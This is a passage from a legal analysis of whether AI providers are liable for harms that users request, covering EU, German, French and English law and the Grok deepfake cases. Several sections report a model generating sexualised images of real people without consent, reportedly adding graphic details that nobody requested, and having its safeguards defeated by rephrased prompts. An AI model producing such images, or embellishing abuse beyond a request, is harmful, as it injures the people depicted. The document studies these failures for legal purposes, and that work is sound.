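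- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

These rules don't require fault, and they would help most with a model whose behaviour even its makers struggle to explain. The Commission withdrew a separate EU proposal that would also have eased proof in fault-based claims over AI.

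The directive covers a narrower range of damage. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of data that they didn't use professionally. Neither financial loss nor invasion of privacy qualifies on its own. An investor who lost money to the scam advertisement therefore couldn't claim. The woman in the sexual image could claim if the picture caused a medically recognised psychological condition, but not for humiliation or loss of privacy alone.

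The directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, also state that information is not a product. Under the old rules, the EU Court of Justice held in the Krone case (2021) that bad advice in a newspaper column didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. A provider will compare the answer to the attack question with that column. The victim's best reply is that generating answers is the software's function, while a newspaper only carries its columnist's advice. No court has yet ruled on these arguments under the new directive.

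### Outputs a criminal asked for

A user who requests a naked picture of a real woman and receives one has no complaint about the product, because it did what he wanted. A harmful output that a criminal deliberately obtained doesn't by itself show that the product is defective, just as a stabbing doesn't show that a sharp kitchen knife is defective.

When a user harms someone else with an AI product, the injured person is a bystander, and American product law generally lets bystanders sue. They can argue that the product lacked a safeguard it should have had. Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson (1988) is a useful comparison. A woman died after taking Tylenol capsules that an unknown person had laced with cyanide. The federal court examined the packaging even though the poisoning was intentional, because its tamper-resistant seals existed to stop poisoners. It ruled for the manufacturer because the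 packaging was reasonably safe, and it did not treat the poisoner's success as proof of a defect.

California's main design test allows a similar inquiry into a chatbot. Under Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury can consider whether a safer alternative was feasible and what it would have cost. In Shamblin, a suicide case, the plaintiffs list alternatives such as ending dangerous conversations and directing users to human help, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

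For the attack question, the obvious alternative is to refuse to say when public places are busy. That would inconvenience millions of people and hardly hinder a killer, so answering is clearly not a defect by this comparison. Refusing to fake a celebrity making impossible investment promises would be little loss to honest users, apart from satirists and people who train bank staff. Refusing to undress a real person in an uploaded photograph would sacrifice almost nothing of value, so failing to refuse is the clearest candidate for a defect, especially when a plain request works at the first attempt.

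One bad output is weak evidence of a defect, since any filter will sometimes fail. A jury could learn much more from the failure rate, the effort needed to defeat the safeguard, and the performance of competing models and the provider's own earlier versions. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that updates to ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025 made violent content easier to obtain, which OpenAI disputes. If the plaintiffs are right, the previous version was a feasible safer design.

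### Proof, money and shared blame

| Claim | What the victim must prove about the provider | What the victim can recover | The user's share of the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiding and abetting (US tort) | It knew of the wrong and gave substantial assistance | Personal and financial losses, sometimes punitive damages | The provider can usually be made to pay for the whole |
| Negligence (US) | It owed a duty, was careless and so caused the harm | Mainly injury and death; financial loss alone is difficult; punitive damages need worse than carelessness | Varies by state |
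| Strict product liability (US) | Its product was defective and the defect caused the harm | Injury, death and damage to other property; punitive damages as for negligence | Varies by state |
| EU directive | Its product was defective and the defect caused the harm, with easier proof | Injury, recognised psychological harm, private property and data | The provider pays for the whole and can try to recover from the user |

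Victims of schemes like the scam advertisement may need the accomplice claim, even though it is the hardest to prove, because many courts refuse to compensate purely financial loss through negligence or product claims. Seeborg, however, let the investors in Bouck pursue negligence for a time.

Shared blame can greatly reduce what a provider owes. For example, a California jury might award a victim $2 million for medical costs and lost earnings and $8 million for pain and suffering, and find the user 80% at fault and the provider 20%. Under California law, the victim could collect the whole $2 million from either, but each would owe only its own share of the $8 million. The provider would owe $3.6 million, and the victim would have to seek the other $6.4 million from a user who is probably dead, imprisoned or penniless. The California Supreme Court held in 2020 that a defendant who commits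 an intentional tort can't reduce what it owes in this way. A court would probably treat a knowing accomplice to a shooting similarly, so a provider that knowingly helped would owe the full $10 million.

Florida normally limits negligent defendants to their own share of the damages, but its Supreme Court held in Merrill Crossings v. McDonald (1997) that a store which negligently failed to prevent a shooting in its car park couldn't shift part of the blame to the gunman. The legislature changed that rule in 2023 for property owners and operators, but not for software makers. If the courts apply Merrill Crossings to OpenAI, the Florida State University plaintiffs could recover full damages from it by proving negligence alone. The EU directive also keeps a manufacturer fully liable when a third party contributes to the harm. Its recitals give the example of an outsider who exploits a security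 flaw, which resembles a user who defeats a model's safeguards. No jury has yet divided fault between an AI provider and a violent user, and *California Cases to Watch in 2026* quotes a lawyer named Yaghoubtil who described this kind of litigation as untested.

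## European Union law

The EU's Product Liability Directive determines who has to pay. For most other claims over harm that users request, EU law determines only when an online service is exempt from liability. National law, usually that of the country where the damage occurred, determines whether anyone is liable. A provider that doesn't qualify for the exemption is therefore not necessarily liable, and a court may still order an exempt provider to stop.

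### Conduits, caches and hosts

The exemptions are in the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation that took them over almost unchanged from the E-Commerce Directive of 2000. They cover three services:

- A mere conduit (Article 4) transmits information or provides access to a network, as an internet access company does. It is exempt if it doesn't start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change the information.
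- A caching service (Article 5) keeps temporary automatic copies to make transmission more efficient.
- A hosting service (Article 6) stores users' information. It is exempt until it knows of illegal content and fails to remove it promptly. In a claim for damages, awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent is enough.

Chatbot providers could realistically rely only on the hosting exemption, because a model does far more than transmit or copy a prompt.

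Article 8 of the DSA bars authorities from imposing a general duty on these services to monitor what they transmit or store. Courts can still order a service to end or prevent a particular infringement. In Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook (2019), the EU Court of Justice allowed an order to remove posts identical or equivalent to one already found unlawful. Article 7 addresses the problem that the Prodigy ruling created in New York by providing that a service doesn't lose its exemption merely because it looks for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. The service still has to act on any illegal content it finds.

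### Who provided the reply

All three exemptions apply only to information "provided by a recipient of the service", meaning a user. The prompt and the photograph in the sexual image case clearly qualify. If a user uploads an unlawful picture and the provider only keeps it in the chat history, the provider can reasonably claim the hosting exemption for that storage.

The output is much harder to bring within the hosting exemption. A provider can argue that the user requested the output, chose its subject and stores it in an account, while the provider's computers processed the request automatically. In support, the provider can cite three Court of Justice cases on when a host becomes too involved to qualify for the exemption.

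In Google France (2010), advertisers had bought Louis Vuitton's trademarks as search keywords to sell imitations. The Court held that Google could be a host if its role was neutral, meaning technical, automatic and passive, with no knowledge of or control over the stored information. Charging for the service didn't make Google's role active. In YouTube and Cyando (2021), the Court held that indexing videos and recommending them to users didn't by itself give YouTube specific knowledge of infringing uploads. AI providers can argue that a model is equally automatic and that nobody at the company knows what it will write.

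The same cases also help victims. In Google France, the Court said that Google's role in drafting the advertising message would be relevant, which seems to cover a provider whose model writes a scam advertisement. In L'Oréal v eBay (2011), the Court held that a marketplace plays an active role if it helps sellers by optimising the presentation of their offers or promoting them. Generating the sales copy is more help than that. The test is also met by either knowledge or control, so even if a provider didn't know about a particular reply, a victim could still argue that it controlled the reply through training and standing instructions.

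A victim can argue more simply that the information came from the service itself. A court then needn't reach the active-role test, which concerns what a service did with its users' information. Under Recital 18 of the DSA, the liability exemptions don't apply to information provided "not by the recipient of the service" but by the intermediary. This seems to clearly cover a paragraph the AI wrote or a naked body it added to a photograph. The Munich court in GEMA v. OpenAI likewise held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the song lyrics.

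Victims have the better argument that the liability exemption for online intermediaries does not apply where the model supplies the unlawful content. The exemption is more plausible when the model only translates or shortens what the user wrote, much as under Section 230 in the United States. The Court of Justice has not decided the point.

### Standalone chatbots and chatbots inside a platform

A standalone chatbot sends its reply to the person who asked. If the user then posts the reply on an unconnected social network, the network is an ordinary host, exempt from liability until it knows the reply is illegal. The chatbot's provider can't rely on that exemption, because its role was to generate the content. The provider may also become a host if it offers a link for sharing conversations publicly, but the shared page would contain the model's words as well as the user's.

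When a platform builds a chatbot into its own service, one group of companies may both generate and host the content. On X, users requested pictures and Grok's account published them. X could argue that it merely hosted posts from an account xAI ran. However, Article 6(2) of the Digital Services Act removes the hosting exemption when the recipient of the service acts under the host's authority or control. X and xAI belong to the same corporate group, but a victim would still have to show which company controlled the account.

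The Commission has added ChatGPT to the services that have extra duties under the DSA because of their size, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. Those duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, both of which are kinds of intermediary. OpenAI may cite this designation as evidence that it is an intermediary, but a company can be an intermediary when its service searches the web or hosts shared conversations and still be the source of a paragraph its model writes.

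Hosting status also brings a duty under Article 18 to inform the police promptly of information suggesting a likely crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A provider that called itself a host for its users' prompts would have difficulty avoiding this duty if its reviewers read a plan for an attack. If the Tumbler Ridge account had been in the EU, the dispute might have focused more on Article 18 than on whether a chatbot company resembles a psychotherapist.

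### Russmedia

The hosting exemption has recently become much less useful against claims based on personal data. In 2018 an unidentified person placed an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace, publi24.ro, stating that a woman offered sexual services and including her photographs and telephone number. The site's owner, Russmedia, removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. A court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court ruled for Russmedia because it was merely a host.

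On 2 December 2025 the Court of Justice held that the marketplace was itself a controller of her data, the term in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for whoever decides why and how to process personal data. According to the press release, CJEU's *Data protection* (2025), the court reasoned that the advertisement reached the public only because of the marketplace. An operator must therefore identify advertisements containing sensitive data, which includes data about a person's sex life, before publishing them, and check whether the advertiser is the person shown. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse to publish unless the person shown has explicitly consented or another GDPR exception applies. It must also take measures against the copying of these advertisements. The E-Commerce Directive's exemption does not release it from these duties.

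The ruling interpreted the old directive, but Article 6 of the DSA now contains the same exemption, as the law firm Heuking's *CJEU denies hosting safe harbour for GDPR infringements* (2026) points out. The EDPB (2026), the EU's board of data protection authorities, treats the DSA and the GDPR as equal in rank. The ruling's scope is disputed. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum on constitutional law, notes that the ruling can be read broadly or narrowly, and one of its posts describes the result as a general obligation to monitor. A narrow reading would limit the duty to check in advance to services like classified advertising, where sensitive data is easy to anticipate.

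For the sexual image, even a narrow reading may be enough. An image service that turns an uploaded photograph of a woman into a naked one contributes more than Russmedia did, and it can tell from the request what kind of picture the user wants. The request doesn't show whether she consented, but Russmedia had to check for consent too. Korpisaari (2026) explains in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment* that the operator may be a joint controller with the user who posts the material. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, each controller responsible for the damage owes the victim full compensation, including for distress, and can then seek a share from the other. The woman wouldn't have to prove that anyone at the provider knew of her picture, but the provider would avoid liability if it proved that it was in no way responsible.

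The ruling has little relevance to the other two requests. The celebrity in the scam advertisement has a data protection claim over the use of their name and face, but the advertisement probably contains no sensitive data, and investors who lose money can't rely on the celebrity's rights. The answer to the attack question contains no personal data.

### Accessories in Germany

Where the exemption doesn't apply, a victim needs a national rule that makes the provider liable. Section 27 of the German Criminal Code punishes anyone who intentionally helps another person commit an intentional offence, with a lower maximum sentence than the principal's. Section 830 of the German Civil Code treats accessories like joint wrongdoers, so a helper is liable to the victim for all of the damage. German civil courts largely borrow the criminal definition of a helper, while American courts often apply different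 tests in criminal and civil cases.

Intent in German law is broader than the English word suggests, because it includes conditional intent, which means recognising that a result is possible and accepting it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues therefore thought that missing safeguards could show that the person responsible for a model had accepted the risk of abuse. Conditional intent covers some of what American lawyers call recklessness, but the person must actually accept the possible result. Someone who seriously trusts that the harm won't happen is only negligent.

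On that definition alone, many shopkeepers would be accessories. The Federal Court of Justice therefore applies a stricter test to neutral assistance, meaning ordinary professional help that a criminal happens to use:

- If the customer's only aim is to commit a crime and the helper knows it, the help is no longer neutral, and the helper is an accessory.
- If the helper merely thinks that a crime is possible, the help is usually lawful. It becomes criminal if the helper saw so high a risk that serving this customer amounted to siding with someone evidently bent on crime.

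In 2000 the court applied this test to a bank employee who had helped customers move money abroad anonymously so that they could evade tax. A 2010 civil case is closer to an AI provider's position. An American broker had given a German seller of stock options access to its automated trading system without checking how the seller treated its customers. The seller was exploiting them with excessive fees. The court held that the broker could be liable as an accessory on the basis of conditional intent. The broker knew of earlier abuses in that trade, so the case doesn't mean that every company with an automated service must investigate its customers.

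### Accomplices in France

Under Article 121-7 of the French Penal Code, an accomplice is a person who "knowingly, by aid or assistance", makes it easier to prepare or commit a crime. A person who gives instructions for committing one is also an accomplice. French courts ask what the helper knew and generally don't require the helper to want the result.

The Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, made this explicit in 2021 in a case against Lafarge, a cement company accused of paying armed groups, including Islamic State, to keep its Syrian factory open. The judges held that a company could be an accomplice to crimes against humanity if it knew that a group was committing or about to commit them and its payments helped the group do so. The company didn't have to share the group's aims, and its wish to continue doing business was merely a motive. The court was deciding whether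 the charge could stand, not whether Lafarge was guilty. Its reasoning is nearly the reverse of Judge Hand's position in Peoni.

Under French law, a company is criminally liable only for offences that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf. A junior reviewer's knowledge might therefore not be enough to convict an AI company. Civil claims are easier, because Article 1240 of the French Civil Code requires anyone who causes damage through their own fault, including carelessness, to pay for it.

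Suppose an employee reads a fraudster's plan, understands it, and keeps the account open solely because the customer pays:

| Law | State of mind required of a helper | Likely result for the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, criminal and civil | Knowledge of the plan, or acceptance of a very high risk | Accessory |
| France, criminal | Knowledge | Accomplice |
| Most US criminal courts | Purpose | Probably not an accomplice without further evidence |
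| California tort law | Actual knowledge | Probably liable if the help was substantial |

### The three requests under German and French law

If no employee has read the answer to the attack question, it makes nobody an accessory under German or French law. The German test treats the possibility that some customer is planning violence as an ordinary business risk, and French law requires knowledge of the offence. If employees had read a credible plan and left the account open, prosecutors could probably meet both countries' tests without the disputes over purpose that American prosecutors face.

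A general chatbot that writes the scam advertisement at the first request is also unlikely to make anyone an accomplice, because the staff know only that fraud is common. Under the German test, a provider faces a much greater risk of liability once it has been warned about a particular customer. A marketing company that keeps generating copy for an advertiser after receiving several fraud complaints about them may have accepted a very high risk, even if nobody is certain that the next advertisement is false.

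For the sexual image, a service that exists to undress people in photographs would have a weak defence in both countries, since its operators know what most customers want. In France, however, there may be no principal offender. Since 2024 the Penal Code has punished people who share sexual deepfakes without the subject's consent, but a user who keeps the picture private does not commit that offence, so the provider can hardly be an accomplice to it. Sexual images of children are different, because creating and possessing them can also be offences.

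### The Amsterdam order

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, sued xAI and two X companies in summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent orders. The court ruled on 26 March (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026). The companies agreed that sexualised images of real people made without their consent were unacceptable, but said they had already taken effective measures. On 6 March their lawyers categorically denied that Grok could still produce such images. On 9 March Offlimits used Grok to generate a sexualised video from a photograph of a real person, and Grok did not check for consent.

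xAI argued that the user generates the image and uses Grok only as an instrument. The judge answered that denying liability doesn't prevent a court from issuing an order. As an intermediary with control over Grok's functions, xAI was the obvious party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it was liable alongside its users. The order therefore doesn't decide who makes the picture. The word "intermediary" might seem to help xAI, but even a genuine host can face an order of this kind under Article 6(4) of the DSA.

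xAI may not generate or distribute sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit permission. The judge based this ban on the GDPR. xAI also may not produce or distribute child sexual abuse material there. Because invented children have no personal data, the judge based that ban on the unwritten duty of care in Dutch tort law. The X companies may not offer Grok on the platform while it breaks the rules that apply to each of them. Each company faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day of breach, up to €10 million.

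The companies weakened their case by saying both that Grok could not produce child abuse images and that nobody could guarantee complete compliance. They also repeated Offlimits's prompts and reported that Grok refused them, but the judge still had doubts. Offlimits (2026), the winning party, argues that xAI must withdraw the function worldwide because Grok can't tell where a victim lives. However, a company could also comply by finding a reliable way to identify Dutch residents. The order took effect at once, but a summary ruling doesn't bind a court that later hears the full case.

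### The Commission and the Paris prosecutors

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform in the EU. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require very large platforms to assess and reduce such risks, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover if they don't. Because this duty applies to X directly, the Commission doesn't need to show that X was an accomplice to any user or had lost the hosting exemption for any picture.

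*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats the investigation as undecided on 3 December. None of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. Vergnolle argues that X should have included all three variants of Grok because each is either part of X's service or a related system. One report classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". These are strong points about the quality of X's assessment, but the Commission will also have to establish how far a standalone Grok app belongs to the X platform.

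The €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X in December 2025 concerned blue checkmarks and transparency, so a judgment on it would not decide anything about Grok's images. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026. X and Musk are asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision that imposed the fine. The US government applied to intervene on their side on 24 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026).

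Only the Paris investigation directly raises accomplice liability. Prosecutors began examining X's algorithms in January 2025 and extended the inquiry to Grok's sexual deepfakes a year later. On 3 February 2026, police searched X's Paris office, and prosecutors announced suspected offences that included complicity in possessing and distributing child sexual abuse images. They also summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, for voluntary interviews in April. X has called the investigation politically motivated.

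Le Monde reported in March, in an article Vergnolle links to, that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. That motive could be important evidence of purpose in a US prosecution. Prosecutors would need it less under Article 121-7, because they could rely on proof that the people in charge knew what Grok was producing and kept providing it. The February announcement describes suspicions, and no French court appears to have ruled on whether X, xAI or Musk was an accomplice.

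### The ban on nudification systems

EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to add sexual deepfakes to the AI Act's prohibited practices, and the ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their explicit consent. A parallel rule covers child sexual abuse material.

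A system's ability to make such a picture doesn't trigger the ban on its own. Under the text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the rule by putting a system on the market in either of two situations:

- Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and correct reported misuse.

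The safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. They must match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk. Providers must also account for foreseeable ways around them. A provider whose filter fails when users merely rephrase a request could therefore be in breach, which undermines the theory in xAI's suit against Harwood that only the user is to blame. For downloadable models, the required corrections depend on what is reasonable given how the provider released the model.

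The AI Act's ban can apply even if a provider neither knew of a particular user nor wanted the abuse. Liability therefore depends on the product's design rather than on state of mind, as in accomplice law. A single failure is weak evidence of a violation because the outcome must be reproducible. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

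The ban doesn't cover all the pictures involved in the scandal that prompted it. A realistic picture of a woman in a bikini is outside it if her intimate parts don't show, and the studies of Grok's output counted many such pictures. The Amsterdam order reaches further, because it forbids undressing people even partly. The ban also largely excludes private users, because it applies to "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Those users are left to national criminal law. A provider can therefore break the AI Act even if the user who made the picture hasn't.

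Regulators enforce the ban, and the regulation leaves victims' remedies to national law. A breach may still help a victim who sues, because it can trigger the new product directive's presumption of a defect, and German law allows damages for breach of a statute that protects the victim's interests. No court has yet decided whether this ban is such a statute. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), and the guidelines may clarify which safeguards are adequate.

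### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a wider liability rule, the AI Liability Directive, which would have let victims ask courts to order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have presumed, unless the defendant proved otherwise, that a provider's fault had caused the AI's output or its failure to produce one. The victim would still have had to prove the fault and show that the output caused the damage. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year.

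The directive would have helped only modestly with user-requested harm. It presumed a causal link between the provider's fault and the output, but the difficult link in the attack question is between the output and a crime that the user chose to commit. It also would have left national courts to decide when helping a user is wrongful. It would have most helped victims who suffer purely financial loss, such as the investors deceived by the scam advertisement, because the product directive doesn't cover them. They must now prove their case under national law without the presumption, and the outcome may depend on which member state's law applies.

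## England, Canada and Australia

England, Canada and Australia have no statute as protective as Section 230, so it is harder for a provider there to end a case by arguing that the output is someone else's content. Victims still face an obstacle, because English tort law doesn't recognise liability for aiding and abetting, and Canadian and Australian courts largely follow English law on this. English criminal law, however, covers some helpers whom most American courts would acquit.

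### Common design in English tort law

In CBS Songs v Amstrad (1988), record companies sued Amstrad over a twin-deck cassette recorder that made fast copies of tapes. Amstrad's advertisement told buyers they could copy their favourite cassettes, and a footnote warned that some copying needed permission. Amstrad could hardly doubt that many buyers would copy music illegally, but the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled in its favour. Lord Templeman reasoned that Amstrad had given buyers the power to copy but not the right, and that each buyer decided alone what to do with the machine. A supplier can be jointly liable for inducing a tort, but generally only if it induces an identifiable person to commit a particular tort.

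In Credit Lyonnais v ECGD (1997), Lord Justice Hobhouse explained in the Court of Appeal that knowingly helping someone commit a tort isn't enough to make the helper jointly liable. The helper must have conspired with the wrongdoer, induced the tort or joined in a common design.

Fish & Fish v Sea Shepherd (2015) arose after activists from Sea Shepherd, an American conservation group, cut open a fish farmer's cage in the Mediterranean and released the tuna. Its British affiliate shared the aims of the campaign and had raised £1,730 for it. The Supreme Court justices agreed that a helper who acts on a common design is liable if the help is more than trivial. By three to two, they held that the affiliate's help was trivial, so it was not liable.

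Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed (2024) added a requirement that an accessory know the essential facts that make the act wrongful. Two siblings ran a clothing company whose logo infringed the Beverly Hills Polo Club trademarks. The company was liable regardless of fault, but the UK Supreme Court held that the siblings were not jointly liable because they lacked that knowledge.

In England, a provider is jointly liable for a user's tort if it gave more than trivial help, had a common design with the user to do the acts that make up the tort, and knew the facts that made those acts wrongful.

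The claim over the attack question fails easily, since nobody at the provider shares the plan or knows of it. But the English rule would probably also protect a company whose reviewer read the plan and left the account open because the customer was paying, since the company would have sold a service to someone whose aims it didn't share. In California, that could be knowing assistance. A negligence claim may also fail. In Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales (2015), the Supreme Court held that the police owed no duty of care to a woman who rang the emergency number before her former partner killed her. A company sued for failing to call the police would rely heavily on that case.

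Investors deceived by the scam advertisement would also struggle, because indifference to a fraud is not a shared design. The celebrity has a better argument. English courts treat a false endorsement as passing off, the tort of misrepresenting one's goods as connected with somebody else. In British Telecommunications v One in a Million (1998), the Court of Appeal held that dealers who registered famous companies' names as internet domains were liable simply for creating "instruments of fraud". An advertisement containing an invented endorsement could arguably be one too, though no English court appears to have applied the idea to a model's output.

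For the sexual image, Amstrad helps providers of downloadable models more than providers of hosted ones. Lord Templeman relied on the fact that Amstrad had no control over its recorders once it had sold them. The same is true of a model that users download, but the provider of a hosted model generates every picture on its own computers. A victim would therefore do better to argue that the hosted provider made the picture. Getty won its limited victory over Stability AI on watermarks without having to prove that the company shared a common design with anyone, because the judge treated the company as using the marks itself.

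### Intention and belief in English criminal law

R v Jogee (2016) requires an accessory to intend to assist or encourage the crime, and to know any existing facts that make it criminal. The decision ended a roughly 30-year-old rule under which people who took part in one crime were guilty of a murder committed by a companion if they had foreseen that it might happen. Foresight is now only evidence of intention.

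A person can intend to assist a crime without wanting it to happen. The justices gave the example of someone who supplies a weapon to a person with no lawful use for it, meaning to equip him for crime but not caring whether he ever uses it. In National Coal Board v Gamble (1959), Mr Justice Devlin wrote that someone who deliberately sells a gun for a murder can be an accessory even if interested only in the profit. Judge Parker took that view in Backun, but Judge Hand's test from Peoni would acquit the same seller. Under English law, an employee who understands a fraudster's plan and keeps the account running for the revenue is therefore probably an accessory.

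The helper must know what type of crime the other person intends. In R v Bainbridge (1960), the defendant had bought cutting equipment that burglars used on a bank. The court held that he had to know they intended a crime of that type, and that suspecting they would do something illegal with the equipment was not enough.

The Serious Crime Act 2007 goes further. It creates three offences, and a helper can be guilty of them even if nobody goes on to commit the crime:

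- Section 44 covers an act capable of encouraging or assisting an offence by someone who intends to encourage or assist it. Foreseeing that result is not enough by itself.
- Section 45 covers someone who believes that the offence will be committed and that the act will encourage or assist it.
- Section 46 covers someone who believes that one or more of several offences will be committed, without knowing which.

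Under sections 45 and 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, a helper can be liable without wanting the crime to be committed. In R v Sadique (2013), the Court of Appeal upheld the section 46 conviction of a man whose business supplied chemicals that drug dealers used as cutting agents.

A company holds a belief only if someone whose state of mind the law attributes to it holds that belief. Courts traditionally looked only to those who directed the company, but Parliament has widened the rule. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 a company may be guilty of any crime that a senior manager commits while acting within actual or apparent authority. Junior employees usually read flagged conversations, so a belief about one particular user would count only if the case went up to senior management. The manager would also have to believe that the offence will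 happen, not just that the threat is credible.

Liability based on beliefs about users in general is a more worrying possibility for providers, because neither section refers to an identified offender. A manager who approves the release of a chatbot, certain that some fraudster will use it, arguably believes that an offence will be committed and that the release will assist it. The same reading would criminalise people who run telephone companies and car factories, so a court would probably look for a more definite offence than an unspecified fraud.

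If it didn't, the provider would depend on section 50, which gives a defence to people who acted reasonably in the circumstances they knew of or reasonably believed to exist. The defendant has to prove it, and the court considers the seriousness of the expected offence and the defendant's stated purpose. Releasing a general chatbot with up-to-date safeguards should qualify. Keeping a feature that undresses strangers in images, after months of complaints, would be much harder to defend. Criminal liability in England would then depend on the provider's precautions, but only if prosecutors were willing to use the law that way.

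### Offences of supplying the tool

Parliament has since dealt with image tools directly by adding section 66I to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 through the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Since 29 June 2026, it has been an offence to make or adapt a program, online service or other tool for generating "purported intimate images" (fake intimate pictures that look like photographs), or to supply or offer one for that use. The maximum sentence is three years, and managers who consented to or connived at the offence are also guilty.

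Whether someone supplies a tool for that use depends on what a reasonable person would think, considering all the circumstances. Prosecutors don't have to prove what the supplier wanted. A supplier has a defence if it proves it took all reasonable steps to stop people from making such pictures without consent.

An undressing app plainly falls within these words, but it is less clear whether a general image model does. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) presented the clause to the House of Lords as a ban on nudification tools, which suggests that ministers mainly had dedicated tools in mind. However, "all the circumstances" could include a provider's marketing, its standing instructions to the model and a long record of abuse. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published in October, gives the police non-binding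 guidance on the offence.

The offence covers acts abroad only if UK nationals or UK bodies commit them. To convict an American company that runs its service from the United States, prosecutors would probably have to show that it supplies the tool in England when someone there uses it. A website that hosts other people's undressing software is liable only if it learns what the software is and fails to remove it promptly.

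Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a separate offence for tools "made or adapted" to create child sexual abuse images. Possessing such a tool is enough to commit the offence, which carries up to five years in prison. People who possess or supply one have a defence if they prove that they neither knew what it was nor had cause to suspect it. According to *Online Safety*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, one target is models optimised for this purpose. Section 72 was not in force when the Act became law in April, and in late August the official text still marked it as awaiting a start date.

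The user also commits an offence. Since 6 February 2026, when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* took effect, it has been a crime to create or request a purported intimate image of an adult without consent. A provider in England can therefore be an accessory even if the user keeps the picture private, which is not the case under French law or the US Take It Down Act.

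### Asato's claim against xAI

Jess Asato, a Labour MP, wrote on 6 January 2026 that using AI to strip women without consent was a form of sexual assault. Within a week, users were asking Grok for sexualised pictures of her. Stanciuc reports that Asato sued xAI in the High Court on 3 June (*A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*, 2026). The law firm Slaughter and May believes this is the first English claim over intimate deepfakes (*Who answers for AI?*, 2026).

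JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) describes claims for misuse of private information, the English privacy tort, and for breach of data protection law. The data protection claim is based on the allegation that xAI was the controller of how Grok was designed, trained and instructed, and of the images it published. Asato, the lawmaker, seeks damages, a declaration, and an order that xAI delete every copy of the images and build permanent technical measures to stop Grok making more.

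Both claims concern xAI's own conduct, so Asato doesn't have to show that the company shared a common design with the users. Her strongest allegation is that Grok turned one of her television interviews into a video of men assaulting her and added details that no user had requested, such as her clothes being pulled up.

xAI, now called SpaceXSI, denies liability in a defence dated 29 October, which Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) describes. It says it has removed images that broke its terms, including a video of Asato being chloroformed. Reasonable viewers would recognise the rest as implausible fictions, it argues, so she had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them.

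This argument has some force, because an invented body reveals nothing about the real one and English judges have repeatedly declined to recognise a general right to one's image. Moosavian (2026), in *How misuse of private information can protect the targets*, answers that the tort already protects private information whether it is true or false. In P v Quigley (2008), a court stopped the online publication of a novella that put a thinly disguised couple into sexual scenes. The case is a useful precedent because readers presumably knew the novella was fiction. Moosavian accepts that the courts would have to adapt a test they developed for newspapers. xAI's free speech rights would carry little weight against the target's privacy, since English courts give sexual exposure a low value as expression.

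On data protection, SpaceXSI argues that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". That is true of any chatbot provider, and it doesn't settle who decided why and how Grok would process a photograph of a real woman. The EU Court of Justice's Russmedia ruling would help Asato, but it came after Brexit, so English judges can consider it without being bound by it. Asato also says the company has admitted that it rewrote users' requests to add graphic details. If the defence does contain that admission, the argument about prompts is much weaker.

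A win for Asato would establish that a developer can be directly liable under privacy or data protection law for images that users requested. Slaughter and May suggest that other torts could follow. A win on the data protection claim seems less likely to have that effect, because data controllers have duties with no counterpart in a case about a shooting or a fraud. By 20 November the parties had exchanged their opening written cases, and no judge had ruled on the merits.

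### Canada

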